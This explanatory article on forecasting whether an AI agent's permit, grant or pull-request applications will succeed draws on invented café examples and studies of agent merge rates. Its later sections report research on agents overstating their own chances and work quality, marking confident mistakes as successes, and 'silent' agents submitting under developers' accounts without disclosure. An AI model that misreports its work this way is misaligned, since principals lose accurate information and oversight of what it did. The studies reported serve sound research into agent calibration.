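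For most approvals, the agent should first look for past applications of the same type, made to the same gatekeeper under the same rules. It can then narrow these by features relevant to the gatekeeper's criteria. For an alcohol licence, these might be the serving hours or how close the neighbours are, but not the menu. Each added feature leaves fewer cases, and when the narrow class becomes too small to trust, the agent can combine it with a broader one.

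### When there are only a few local cases

Suppose the café's agent finds eight comparable alcohol licence applications at the city's office (these figures are invented too). The office approved six and refused one, and one applicant withdrew after an official warned that the application would fail. The local approval rate is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Offices across the wider region have approved 60% of similar applications.

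Eight cases are too few to show that the local office is more generous. An office that approves 60% of applications in the long run will approve at least six out of eight about 32% of the time. Still, the local cases are the only direct evidence about the people who will decide, so the agent should not discard them. It can treat the wider class as if it were ten extra local cases, six of them approvals:

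(6 + 6) / (8 + 10) = 12/18 = 67%

In general, if *s* of *n* local applications succeeded and the wider class has an approval rate *b* and a weight of *m* cases, the estimate is

(*s* + *m* × *b*) / (*n* + *m*)

With many local cases, the wider class barely changes the estimate. If the office had approved 60 of 80 applications, the estimate would be 73%, close to the local rate of 75%. The formula also stops an agent from treating a short run of approvals as a sign of certain approval. Three approvals out of three would give an estimate of 69% rather than 100%.

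The weight depends on how much offices differ. If they all decide alike, the regional rate is almost as good as a local one and should have a large weight. If each office goes its own way, the weight should be small. A common statistical model, the beta-binomial, makes this exact. If the offices' true approval rates have a standard deviation of *v* around *b*, the weight is

*m* = *b*(1 − *b*) / *v*² − 1

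| Spread between offices (*v*) | Weight (*m*) | Estimate for the café |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 95 | 61% |
| 15 percentage points | 10 | 67% |
| 20 percentage points | 5 | 69% |

An agent with records from a dozen offices can estimate how much approval rates vary between them. It should allow for the observed rates varying more than the true rates when each is based on only a few cases. Without such records, the agent has to guess the weight, though in this example even a very poor guess changes the answer by only a few points.

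The agent's best forecast for the next application is 67%, but under the same model there is a 95% chance that the office's true approval rate lies between 44% and 86%. More records would narrow this range, so it might be worth asking the office for older decisions if the principal is about to sign a long lease.

### When the rules have changed

Older decisions help only if the office would decide them the same way today. When the rules have changed, the agent should check which past outcomes depended on the old rules. For example, a Swedish office might have received 100 applications for permanent alcohol licences while the rules still required a kitchen, approved 60, refused 20 only because the applicant had no kitchen, and refused 20 for other reasons.

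The overall approval rate was 60%, but the kitchen rule could not have blocked a café with a kitchen. Its rate was 60 out of 80, or 75%, both before and after the change. A bar without a kitchen had no chance before the change and might now have a chance close to 75%. Its chance could also be lower, because officials who saw that there was no kitchen may not have looked for other problems.

New rules can also change who applies. The US energy regulator overhauled the grid-connection process in 2023. Developers must now risk larger deposits and show they control 90% of the site before they can file a request. PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it dealt with its backlog, and began to favour projects that were ready to build over those that had applied first. Its active queue fell from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 in June 2026, according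 to S&P Global (2026). Another 715 projects, totalling more than 200 gigawatts, then qualified for study in the first round under the new process.

Neither the old record nor the latest year is a good guide for those 715 projects. The 13% completion rate includes many developers who applied when applying was cheaper, and is probably too low for applicants who have met the new conditions. The latest withdrawals include a clear-out of old requests. Developers withdrew 733 gigawatts nationwide in 2025 but 245 in the first half of 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The American Public Power Association reported that Berkeley Lab considers it too early to judge the full effect of the reforms.

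The formula for small samples can also help here, treating decisions under the new rules as the local cases and the old record as the wider class. Suppose the Swedish office has decided six applications from cafés with kitchens since the change and approved three. If the old approval rate of 75% counts as ten cases, the estimate is (3 + 7.5) / 16, or 66%. If the change was large, the old record should have less weight. Counting it as four cases would give an estimate of 60%.

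## Adjusting the approval rate when an AI agent applies

Nearly all the approval rates an agent can find come from applications by people. The café's licensing office approved six of eight applications, but an agent's application may differ from a restaurant owner's, and the office may treat it differently. The best evidence on this comes from software, where agents and people send pull requests to the same maintainers.

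### Passing the tests and passing review

In March 2026, METR published an experiment on work that passes automatic tests but still needs a person's approval. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores solutions to real problems from open-source projects by running such tests. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions and decided whether to accept each one or ask for changes. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

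Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this correction, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. Roughly half the solutions that passed the tests would have failed review.

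All of those patches had been merged once, but 68% passed a second review. An agent whose work is as good as an experienced developer's may therefore still be refused on the first attempt.

METR cautions that the agents had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise after feedback, and it does not claim that the agents could not pass review. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the experiment dates from 2025.

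Revision seems to matter a lot. Nachuma and Zibran read the discussions of 60 agent-written pull requests, choosing both merged and unmerged ones. In 32 of them, the main influence on the outcome was a reviewer's specific feedback and the agent's response to it. Maintainers merged 30 of those 32 and none of the other 28. Reviewers may save their feedback for proposals they already like, so an agent can't use 30 out of 32 as the chance that a revision will succeed. But METR's single-attempt figures are probably too low for an agent that can revise.

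### Agents and people in the same projects

METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions, but *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared real decisions in five projects that received many pull requests from both agents and people. Between January and June 2025, agents opened 1,059 pull requests and people opened 953. Almost all the agents' pull requests came from Devin, a coding agent.

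| What happened | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the author reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Someone other than the author approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged, overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

Overall, agents' pull requests were merged about half as often as people's, but merging without approval accounts for more than half of that 39-point gap. Many of the human authors could merge their own work. When a person's pull request went in without approval, the author had merged it 88% of the time. If people's unapproved pull requests had gone in as rarely as agents' did, the overall rate for people would have been about 57% (0.53 × 0.96 + 0.47 × 0.12).

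The rest of the gap arises at the approval step and varies widely by project. In crewAI, third parties approved 31 of 283 pull requests from agents and 205 of 284 from people. In the other four projects combined, the approval rates work out to about 44% for agents and 45% for people. That comparison is uneven because Airbyte, one of the four, let people merge most of their work without approval. Qi and colleagues found that an agent's odds of approval were 0.23 times a person's when the project, the size of the change and the author's standing were held fixed.

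One case from crewAI suggests that the code was sometimes not the problem. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity after eight days. A few weeks later, a developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

The comparison in the last row of the table, where agents appear level with people, is too favorable to agents. Insiders who can merge their own work lower the human figure, because they don't need anyone else to merge it. An agent working for an outsider would do better to look up how often the project accepts work from human outsiders.

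The gap also appears in a larger, more recent sample. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, collected 1,130 pull requests written by agents and 1,130 written by people, all aimed at improving software performance. The two groups were matched by week of submission, and the sample runs to June 2026. Projects had merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's.

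The typical wait for a merged proposal was 5 hours for agents and 19 hours for people. These times leave out every proposal that failed or was still waiting, so, as Peng and colleagues point out, it would be a mistake to tell a principal that maintainers answer agents faster. Suppose maintainers merge 54 of an agent's 100 proposals within hours and close the other 46 after a month. The median wait for a merge might be 5 hours, while the average wait for an answer would be about two weeks.

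Self-merging can also make approval times look short. In a wider set of performance fixes by agents, Qi and colleagues found 306 that the agent's own operator had merged, 209 of them within an hour. Hardly any of those quick merges had a written comment from a person. An agent can't use them to estimate how long an outside reviewer would take.

### Why agents' work fares differently

Pull request size probably explains part of the gap. In Peng and colleagues' sample, the median agent pull request changed 130.5 lines, compared with 81 for the median human one. Nachuma and Zibran found that maintainers were less likely to merge larger changes. A principal can address this by asking the agent for smaller proposals.

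The kind of task explains less of the gap between agents and people. Both used much the same kinds of optimization in Peng and colleagues' sample. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) adjusted for the type of change in pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks, and the gap did not change.

In their study of 349,156 pull requests, Barrak and colleagues also show how the choice of projects can reverse a comparison. They separated "disclosed" agents, whose involvement is visible on the pull request, from "silent" agents, which work under a developer's account but leave traces in the code's history.

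| Who wrote it | Merged, all projects | Difference from people in the same project |
|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | |
| Silent agents | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall but do worse than people within the same project, after allowing for size. Their overall rate is high because they tend to work in projects that merge more of everyone's proposals. People had a merge rate of 86.2% in projects with silent agents and 75.6% elsewhere. An agent that started its estimate from silent agents' overall rate of 87.4% would be using a rate that reflects projects where approval is easier to get.

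The gap in approval rates between silent and disclosed agents may not be due only to disclosing that AI was involved. A developer who submits an agent's code under their own name may have checked it first, and may be someone the maintainers know. Barrak and colleagues also read 60 refused agent pull requests and found only four where the reason explicitly concerned agent-written work. They could find no reason for 27.

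In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. This design separates the effect of the labels from the quality of the code. The AI label had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings, while a junior job title lowered them. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study at a Chinese technology company that did find a penalty for AI use, which came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

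The label in the Microsoft experiment named a human author who had used AI, so the experiment doesn't show how reviewers treat an agent that applies alone. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, is closer to that case. Most respondents said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less, were more likely to withhold approval when unsure, and valued a clear statement of who was responsible. Self-reports can be wrong, but both results would make sense if reviewers mind the use of AI less than the lack of a person who will answer for the work.

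Having a trusted human submit an agent's work does not close the whole gap in approval rates. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects merged pull requests made with the agent Claude Code less often than those the same people wrote without it. Most of the stated reasons for rejection concerned the project's own context. An agent can write correct code that duplicates something the project already has or ignores an unwritten convention.

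The evidence on the quality of agents' code is mixed. METR's maintainers turned down working code for faults such as poor style and breaking other parts of the program. But Barrak and colleagues found wasteful design choices in 10.4% of agent pull requests and 10.3% of human ones from the same projects. Qi and colleagues tested 30 agent-written performance fixes that projects had merged, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. They also found no link between including tests and getting accepted.

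These findings are easier to reconcile if quality affects approval mainly when someone reviews the work closely. METR paid its maintainers to read every patch, but in ordinary projects, 37% of the rejections that Qi and colleagues studied came within a day and without a comment from any person.

A gatekeeper's own history with agents predicted acceptance much better. Acceptance of performance fixes rose from roughly a third to 70% as the agent built up a record of merged work in the project. It was 33% in the projects that had merged the fewest of their other agent pull requests and 84% in those that had merged the most. A good record may not cause acceptance, since some projects may suit agents better, but a forecaster can use it either way.

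### When gatekeepers change their rules

Some gatekeepers have responded to a surge of AI-written applications with new limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, found evidence that AI tools had let lead scientists submit more than 40 applications in a single round. NIH (2025) capped each lead scientist at six applications a year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025. Resubmissions count towards the cap, so an agent that submits an application and later revises and resubmits it uses two of the scientist's six.

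Under the same notice, NIH will not consider applications that AI has substantially developed. If NIH detects this after making an award, it may suspend or terminate the grant. The University of California, San Francisco asks its scientists to certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, according to its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. If an agent has written most of a proposal, the scientist can't honestly sign that certification, and the funder's past approval rate no longer applies. The rate remains relevant if the scientist writes the proposal and the agent helps with only limited parts.

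Rules can also change several times in quick succession. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, once had a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. By October 2026, curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* stated that there was no bounty or other reward. An agent can still get a report accepted, but its chance of success is now zero if its principal defined success as being paid.

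That month, curl's lead developer announced another change in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). From 26 October, people had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. He blamed an "avalanche" of reports that had overloaded the maintainers. The team would close any such report sent through the private channel and ask the sender to refile it publicly. Anyone who later counts closed reports as refusals will get an approval rate that is too low.

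Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, called reports made with AI "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. Two days later, however, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, described a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests of uneven quality. curl had responded by allowing each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI. A careful agent's odds of acceptance may have barely changed, but it may have to wait longer and make fewer attempts.

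Most written policies are more welcoming than these examples suggest. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 AI policies from popular software projects and well-known organizations. Of these, 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI-written code and 14.9% forbade it. But 67.3% required substantial human involvement, such as reviewing and understanding the code, and 48.8% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. If a project requires disclosure, an agent must not assume the better odds of agents that don't disclose their use of AI, because it would have to break the rule to get them.

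The policies are also very new. Of 92 files devoted to AI policy that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 dated from 2026, and projects had already revised half of them. Even a year-old merge rate may therefore describe a process that no longer exists. Some projects restrict all outside contributors, whether or not they use AI. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) lists Ladybird, which accepts pull requests only from its maintainers, and Ghostty, which wants contributors to get an issue accepted before they send code. The paper notes that AI may not be the only reason for Ladybird's rule.

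### Shifting and widening the estimate

If the rules allow the application, the agent can start from the approval rate for comparable human applicants and adjust it. Suppose a project merges 75% of pull requests from human outsiders, or odds of 3 to 1. In Barrak and colleagues' data, the drop of 10.4 points from 78.9% multiplies the odds by about 0.58. An agent that discloses its involvement would then have odds of 1.74 to 1, or a 64% chance.

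| Evidence used for the adjustment | Odds multiplied by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Silent agents, Barrak and colleagues | 0.80 | 71% |
| Disclosed agents, Barrak and colleagues | 0.58 | 64% |
| Approval by a third party, Qi and colleagues | 0.23 | 41% |

The 0.23 comes from only five projects and mostly from one agent in early 2025, so 64% is a more sensible starting point. But the spread in the table shows how far off 64% could be for a particular project.

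The project's own decisions about agents should count for more than these general figures. Suppose the project has merged four of the ten agent pull requests it has decided on. The agent can use the formula for small samples, with those ten as the local cases and 64% as the rate for the wider class, weighted as five cases. The estimate becomes (4 + 5 × 0.64) / (10 + 5), or 48%.

The approval rate is harder to adjust for permits because there appear to be no published rates for applications that agents prepared. Some of the problems seen in code review may still apply. Like a maintainer, an official may be overworked, may want a person to take responsibility, and may know local facts that are missing from the agent's documents. Missing local facts could be a bigger problem for permits, since an agent can read all of a project's code but can't visit the neighborhood.

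But the size of the gap in code review should not carry over to alcohol licences. Much of the difference in Qi and colleagues' five projects came from people merging their own code, and nobody can approve their own licence. A Swedish municipality also has a legal deadline for deciding, whereas a maintainer can ignore a stranger's proposal indefinitely. Officials apply criteria set by law, and the person who signs is the applicant even if an agent filled in the form. Research grants are closer to code review, because expert judgement plays a larger part and funders such as NIH have rules about AI.

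In the invented café example, the principal measures the pavement and checks and signs every application. Her applications should therefore contain few of the mistakes an agent working alone would make, and there is no good evidence for moving the alcohol licence estimate away from 67%. An agent that applied without such checks should lower its estimate, but the size of the reduction would be a guess.

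Even with the checks, the agent should be less sure of the 67% than it would be for a human applicant. It can, for example, halve the weight of all the evidence, which reduces the equivalent of 12 approvals in 18 cases to 6 in 9. The estimate stays at 67%, but the 95% range for the true approval rate widens from 44–86% to 35–91%.

The wider range also lets the agent learn faster from applications like its own. If the office refused a similar application that an agent had prepared for another café, the estimate would fall to 60% (6 out of 10). With the evidence at full weight, it would fall only to 63% (12 out of 19).

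## Estimating whether the agent will do its own part

An approval rate describes applications that somebody prepared and sent, so before relying on one, the café's agent needs to know how likely it is to prepare a proper application itself. Researchers have asked many models to estimate their chances of completing tasks whose outcomes could be checked. Most gave probabilities that were far too high, though some could tell roughly which tasks they were more likely to complete.

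Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the probability formally:

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model *M* succeeds at task *t*, given information *I*)

IS stands for "I succeed". The information might be only the task description, or it might include half-finished work or the final result, so an estimate means little unless we know at what stage the agent made it. A second agent built on the same model can also make the estimate in place of the agent that does the work.

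For a permit, "succeeds" could mean that someone who checked the application on its due date against the office's published requirements and the actual premises would find nothing missing or wrong.

### Betting on their own success

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments with models released between 2024 and November 2025. In the first, they asked each model for its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had it attempt them separately. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

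The second experiment tested what models do with their estimates. Each model played a contractor who received nine offers of programming work in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The models could do only half of the jobs. A model that estimates its chance of success at *p* should expect to earn *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1 dollars, by accepting. To maximize average profit, it should accept whenever *p* is above 50%. A model that put its chance at 80% on every job would expect 60 cents from each and accept them all, but it would only break even on average. A model that could perfectly identify the jobs it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

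The models did badly because their probability estimates were too high. Given those estimates, they chose fairly rationally. Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off in estimated probability above which each model accepted jobs and below which it declined them, allowing the cut-off to vary with the money made so far. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions and were consistent with a player who wants more money and dislikes risk.

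Experience of failure helped some models more than others. The models could see their earlier jobs and results, and were instructed to keep past failures in mind. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) became much choosier, accepting only about half the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) hardly changed and made almost nothing. Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was more capable than several of them.

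Even Sonnet 3.5 did not get better at recognizing which jobs it could do. It became more cautious about all of them, and its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. No model lowered its average estimate to the true 50%. Reminding an agent of its past failures may therefore change which tasks it attempts without correcting the probability it reports to its principal.

### Before, during and after the work

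Kaddour and colleagues gave three models from late 2025 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of fairly large software changes. A second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before and after the work. Before the work, it could read the project's code but not run it. Afterwards, it could also see the proposed change. In another version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

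| Model | Succeeded | Before | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All nine averages were much too high. The estimates also separated successes from failures poorly, in some cases barely better than guessing. For all three models, the estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary estimates made afterwards, though with 100 tasks this difference could be chance.

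Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking result makes the reviewing agent more confident. On one task involving a web browser's dark-mode setting, the first estimate of success was 45% because the agent might not find the setting's exact name. The reviewing agent raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

A principal would have got better probabilities by ignoring these estimates and using each model's overall success rate. Forecasting 35% for every GPT-5.2-Codex task gives a Brier score of 0.23 (0.35 × 0.65), while the best of the model's three sets of estimates scored 0.31. The corresponding scores are 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude. A success rate that was off by ten percentage points would add only 0.01 to the fixed forecast's score.

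Asking for estimates during the work did not help much. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. Its confidence fell on successful tasks as well as failed ones, and its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. The average passed the true success rate of 27% on the way down, so the model would have looked well calibrated at that moment.

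In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for an estimate after every action on 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, and more overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. Confidence rose in this study and fell in the other, so a principal shouldn't read much into a change in an agent's confidence partway through a job.

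An early estimate can be uninformative on research tasks. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, August 2026), five open-weight models, the newest from 2026, searched the web for answers to hard questions. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded, and the AUROC was about 0.60. By the end, the AUROC had risen to 0.85, so the models had become good at ranking their attempts by likelihood of success. They were still badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 65%.

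On one benchmark, the agents abandoned one line of search for another at least once in 87% of attempts, so their confidence halfway through an attempt often referred to an approach they later dropped. They switched less often on command-line tasks, where each action changes files and limits what they can do next. Halfway confidence was more informative there, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested.

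Final confidence was informative in web research but largely uninformative in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks. This may be because an agent can check an answer it has found against each clue in the question, while the coding reviewers could read a patch but not run it. If so, the estimate for a finished application should be more useful when the agent has a detailed list of requirements to check the application against.

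### Looking for bugs and recalibrating

The instruction to look for bugs lowered each model's average estimate by 12 to 15 points. The models may have found real faults, or the instruction may have made them more pessimistic about every patch. To distinguish these explanations, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far confidence fell on good and bad patches.

Claude's estimate fell by 16 points on patches that failed and 8 on those that worked, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. This suggests that the reviewers were finding real faults, although neither difference was statistically significant. In one case, a patch that was supposed to make a library website show an extra identifier failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%.

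GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell by 12 points on bad patches and 11 on good ones. The instruction made the reviewer more pessimistic but no better at spotting failures. If the estimates are only too high, past results show how much to lower them, without a new prompt.

*Platt scaling* is a standard way to do this. It converts a stated confidence *s* into a new probability using a curve fitted to past outcomes:

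new probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* × *s* + *b*))

Fitting sets *a* and *b* so that the new probabilities match how often past tasks succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues measured the *expected calibration error*, which groups forecasts into bands and averages the gap between the stated probability and the success rate in each. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it was 0.42 with an ordinary review, 0.30 with a search for bugs, and 0.01 when they applied Platt scaling to the ordinary review's probabilities.

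Recalibration does not help an agent choose between tasks. As long as *a* is positive, the curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Because GPT-5.2-Codex was almost as confident about its failures as its successes, the fitted curve must be nearly flat, with most forecasts close to 35%. These forecasts would be calibrated, but they would give the principal little help in deciding which patches to trust.

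### Newer models

More recent tests show that the size of the error varies by model, and that at least one model errs in a different direction from the others. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared three models from this year on command-line tasks, asking for an estimate before any work began. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, was overconfident by 13 points. Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device, were overconfident by 22 and 38 points. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points, in the same order.

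On one of the harder tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A principal who saw only the two estimates could not have told which was more reliable, but a short record of each model's past forecasts would have helped.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs and then score their own work out of 100, without seeing the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored themselves about 20 points too high on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored itself too high, sometimes above 90 when the true score was below 50. But Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, usually scored itself more than 10 points too low.

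These are scores for the quality of the work, not probabilities of success, but they show the risk of applying one model's correction to the next. Subtracting 20 points from Opus 5's scores because Opus 4.8's needed that correction would leave them about 30 points too low. Adding a fixed amount to correct for underestimation is also unsafe, because on one large program both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol guessed about 70 when the true scores were below 15. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also studied GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but tested how well those models predicted their running time, not the quality of their work.

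*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, November 2026) has the clearest example of poor calibration combined with useful discrimination. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. They excluded 13, mostly because the problems were already solved or badly stated. The model's average estimate in August for the remaining 87 was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.09 it would have scored by forecasting 10% for every problem.

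Its AUROC, however, was 0.71. It settled four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems should have started with the ones the model rated most likely, but expected about four solutions rather than the 13 or more that its estimates implied.

Part of this overconfidence may come from how the model chose the problems. If its estimates contain errors, a list of the problems it rates highest will include many that it has overrated. Likewise, if an agent picks the most promising of 20 grants to apply for, its estimate for that grant is probably too high, even if its estimates for all 20 are right on average.

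### From code to paperwork

Most of these results come from coding tasks. They are good evidence that an agent's confidence can be far above its success rate, even after it has finished the work, but they don't show how big the error will be for a permit application. Kaddour and colleagues chose tasks so hard that all three models failed on at least 65% of them, which left plenty of room for overconfidence. If an agent completes 95% of food registrations correctly, even a forecast of 100% is only five percentage points too high.

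An application can also contain mistakes that nobody could find by reading it. A second agent with the same documents could easily have approved Mona's sketch of the pavement. The results from coding support having a reviewer check an application against the published requirements, but not relying on the reviewer to confirm facts about the site.

A run without errors is also weak evidence that the agent did its part correctly. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that orders groceries and adds the delivery to a calendar. Every request goes through, so the agent states 90% confidence, but it forgot to choose a delivery slot and the date defaulted to today. Similarly, a licensing portal may accept an upload without checking whether it is the right document.

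### Learning from the agent's record

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to base an agent's confidence on experience. Their system stores each past task with the agent's stated confidence, the outcome and a short lesson. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar cases in which the agent stated about the same confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the agent these cases, prompts it for a revised estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate.

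In tests with four models from 2025 and 2026, a system based on past cases raised the average AUROC from 0.72 for stated confidence to 0.86 on tasks in simulated everyday apps, where a failed attempt often looks fine. Unlike Platt scaling, the system can change the order of the forecasts, because two tasks with the same stated confidence may resemble different past cases. On a set of programming problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59 and a calibration error of 0.11. Platt scaling left both almost unchanged, while the system reached 0.83 and 0.05.

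The record is useful only if someone other than the agent decides whether each task succeeded. When Zhang and colleagues let the models grade their own past work, the results were worse than with no outcomes, because the models marked their most confident mistakes as successes. An outside grader that agreed with the true outcome 91% of the time preserved most of the benefit. For permits, the office's requests for missing documents could show whether the agent did its part, or a person could check each application.

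The record should also come from the same model. Using another model's record lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on most datasets, since models share many difficulties but also have their own weaknesses. Using records from a different kind of task typically lowered it by 0.08. An agent that has only written code therefore has little relevant experience when it prepares its first alcohol licence application.

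A record shows which kinds of task are hard better than it shows whether the current attempt has gone wrong, so the application itself still needs a review. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found the same limit when training a small agent to predict its own outcomes.

### A procedure for the agent's own part

Taken together, these results suggest the following steps:

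1. Find the agent's success rate on similar tasks, as judged by someone else. If it has no record, use that of another agent on the same model.
2. Ask for an estimate before work starts, and write it down. This is the figure to use in deciding whether to begin, after correcting it in the same way as in step 4.
3. When the work is finished, have a separate reviewer look for faults. Let the agent fix them, then ask the reviewer for a probability.
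4. Recalibrate that probability using the outcomes of past tasks that received a similar one at the same stage.

The reviewer should be a capable model. Suvarna and colleagues asked models to pick the best of 32 attempts at each task. On the easier benchmark, GLM-5.2 achieved 53% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 28% to 31% for the small models. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its own 32 attempts successful when only one was.

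It is less clear whether the reviewer should come from a different company. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave higher estimates to its own patches than to Gemini's, but Gemini also gave GPT's patches higher estimates than its own. Agreement between models is not very reassuring either. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. A review that looked for bugs cost $0.52 per task and an ordinary one cost $0.23, both far less than the fee for a second licence application.

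Suppose the café's agent has prepared 40 similar permit applications, and an outside checker found 32 of them complete and correct, or 80% (these figures are invented). Before starting on the alcohol licence, the agent gives itself 95%. The reviewer then notices that the lease is missing a page. The agent adds it, and the reviewer gives the corrected application 90%. In the past, the reviewer gave about 90% to 20 applications, and 17 of them turned out to be correct. The formula for small samples, with the overall rate of 80% counting as ten cases, gives

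(17 + 10 × 0.80) / (20 + 10) = 25/30 = 83%

With only 20 cases, this is safer than fitting a curve. An agent with hundreds of graded applications could fit Platt scaling to the older cases and check it on the newer ones.

The agent should compare this 83% with the share of other people's applications that are complete when they arrive. If the two are about the same, it can keep the 67% estimate for getting the alcohol licence, but if nearly everyone else's applications are complete, it should lower that estimate. Multiplying the 83% by the 67% would count ordinary mistakes twice, because the 67% comes from real applications, some of which also had missing pages and wrong drawings.

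An approval rate also leaves out applications that never reached the office, so the agent has to account separately for the chance that it fails to file, or files too late to get a decision by the deadline.

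## Combining several approvals into one probability

The café needs all four gatekeepers to agree, so the agent has to combine four probabilities into one. People tend to do this badly even when they know each probability exactly. In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) had participants choose between bets on drawing marbles. One paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or about 48%, compared with 50% for the single draw.

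Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red. They again chose the worse bet, since the seven-draw bet had a 52% chance of winning (1 − 0.9⁷) and the single draw had a 50% chance. These choices show the direction of people's errors but not the size, because the chances differed by only two percentage points in each comparison.

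In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman attributed the pattern to *anchoring*. People start from a number in front of them, here the 90% for one draw, and adjust it too little. In another demonstration, students given five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median answer of 512, while those given the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320.

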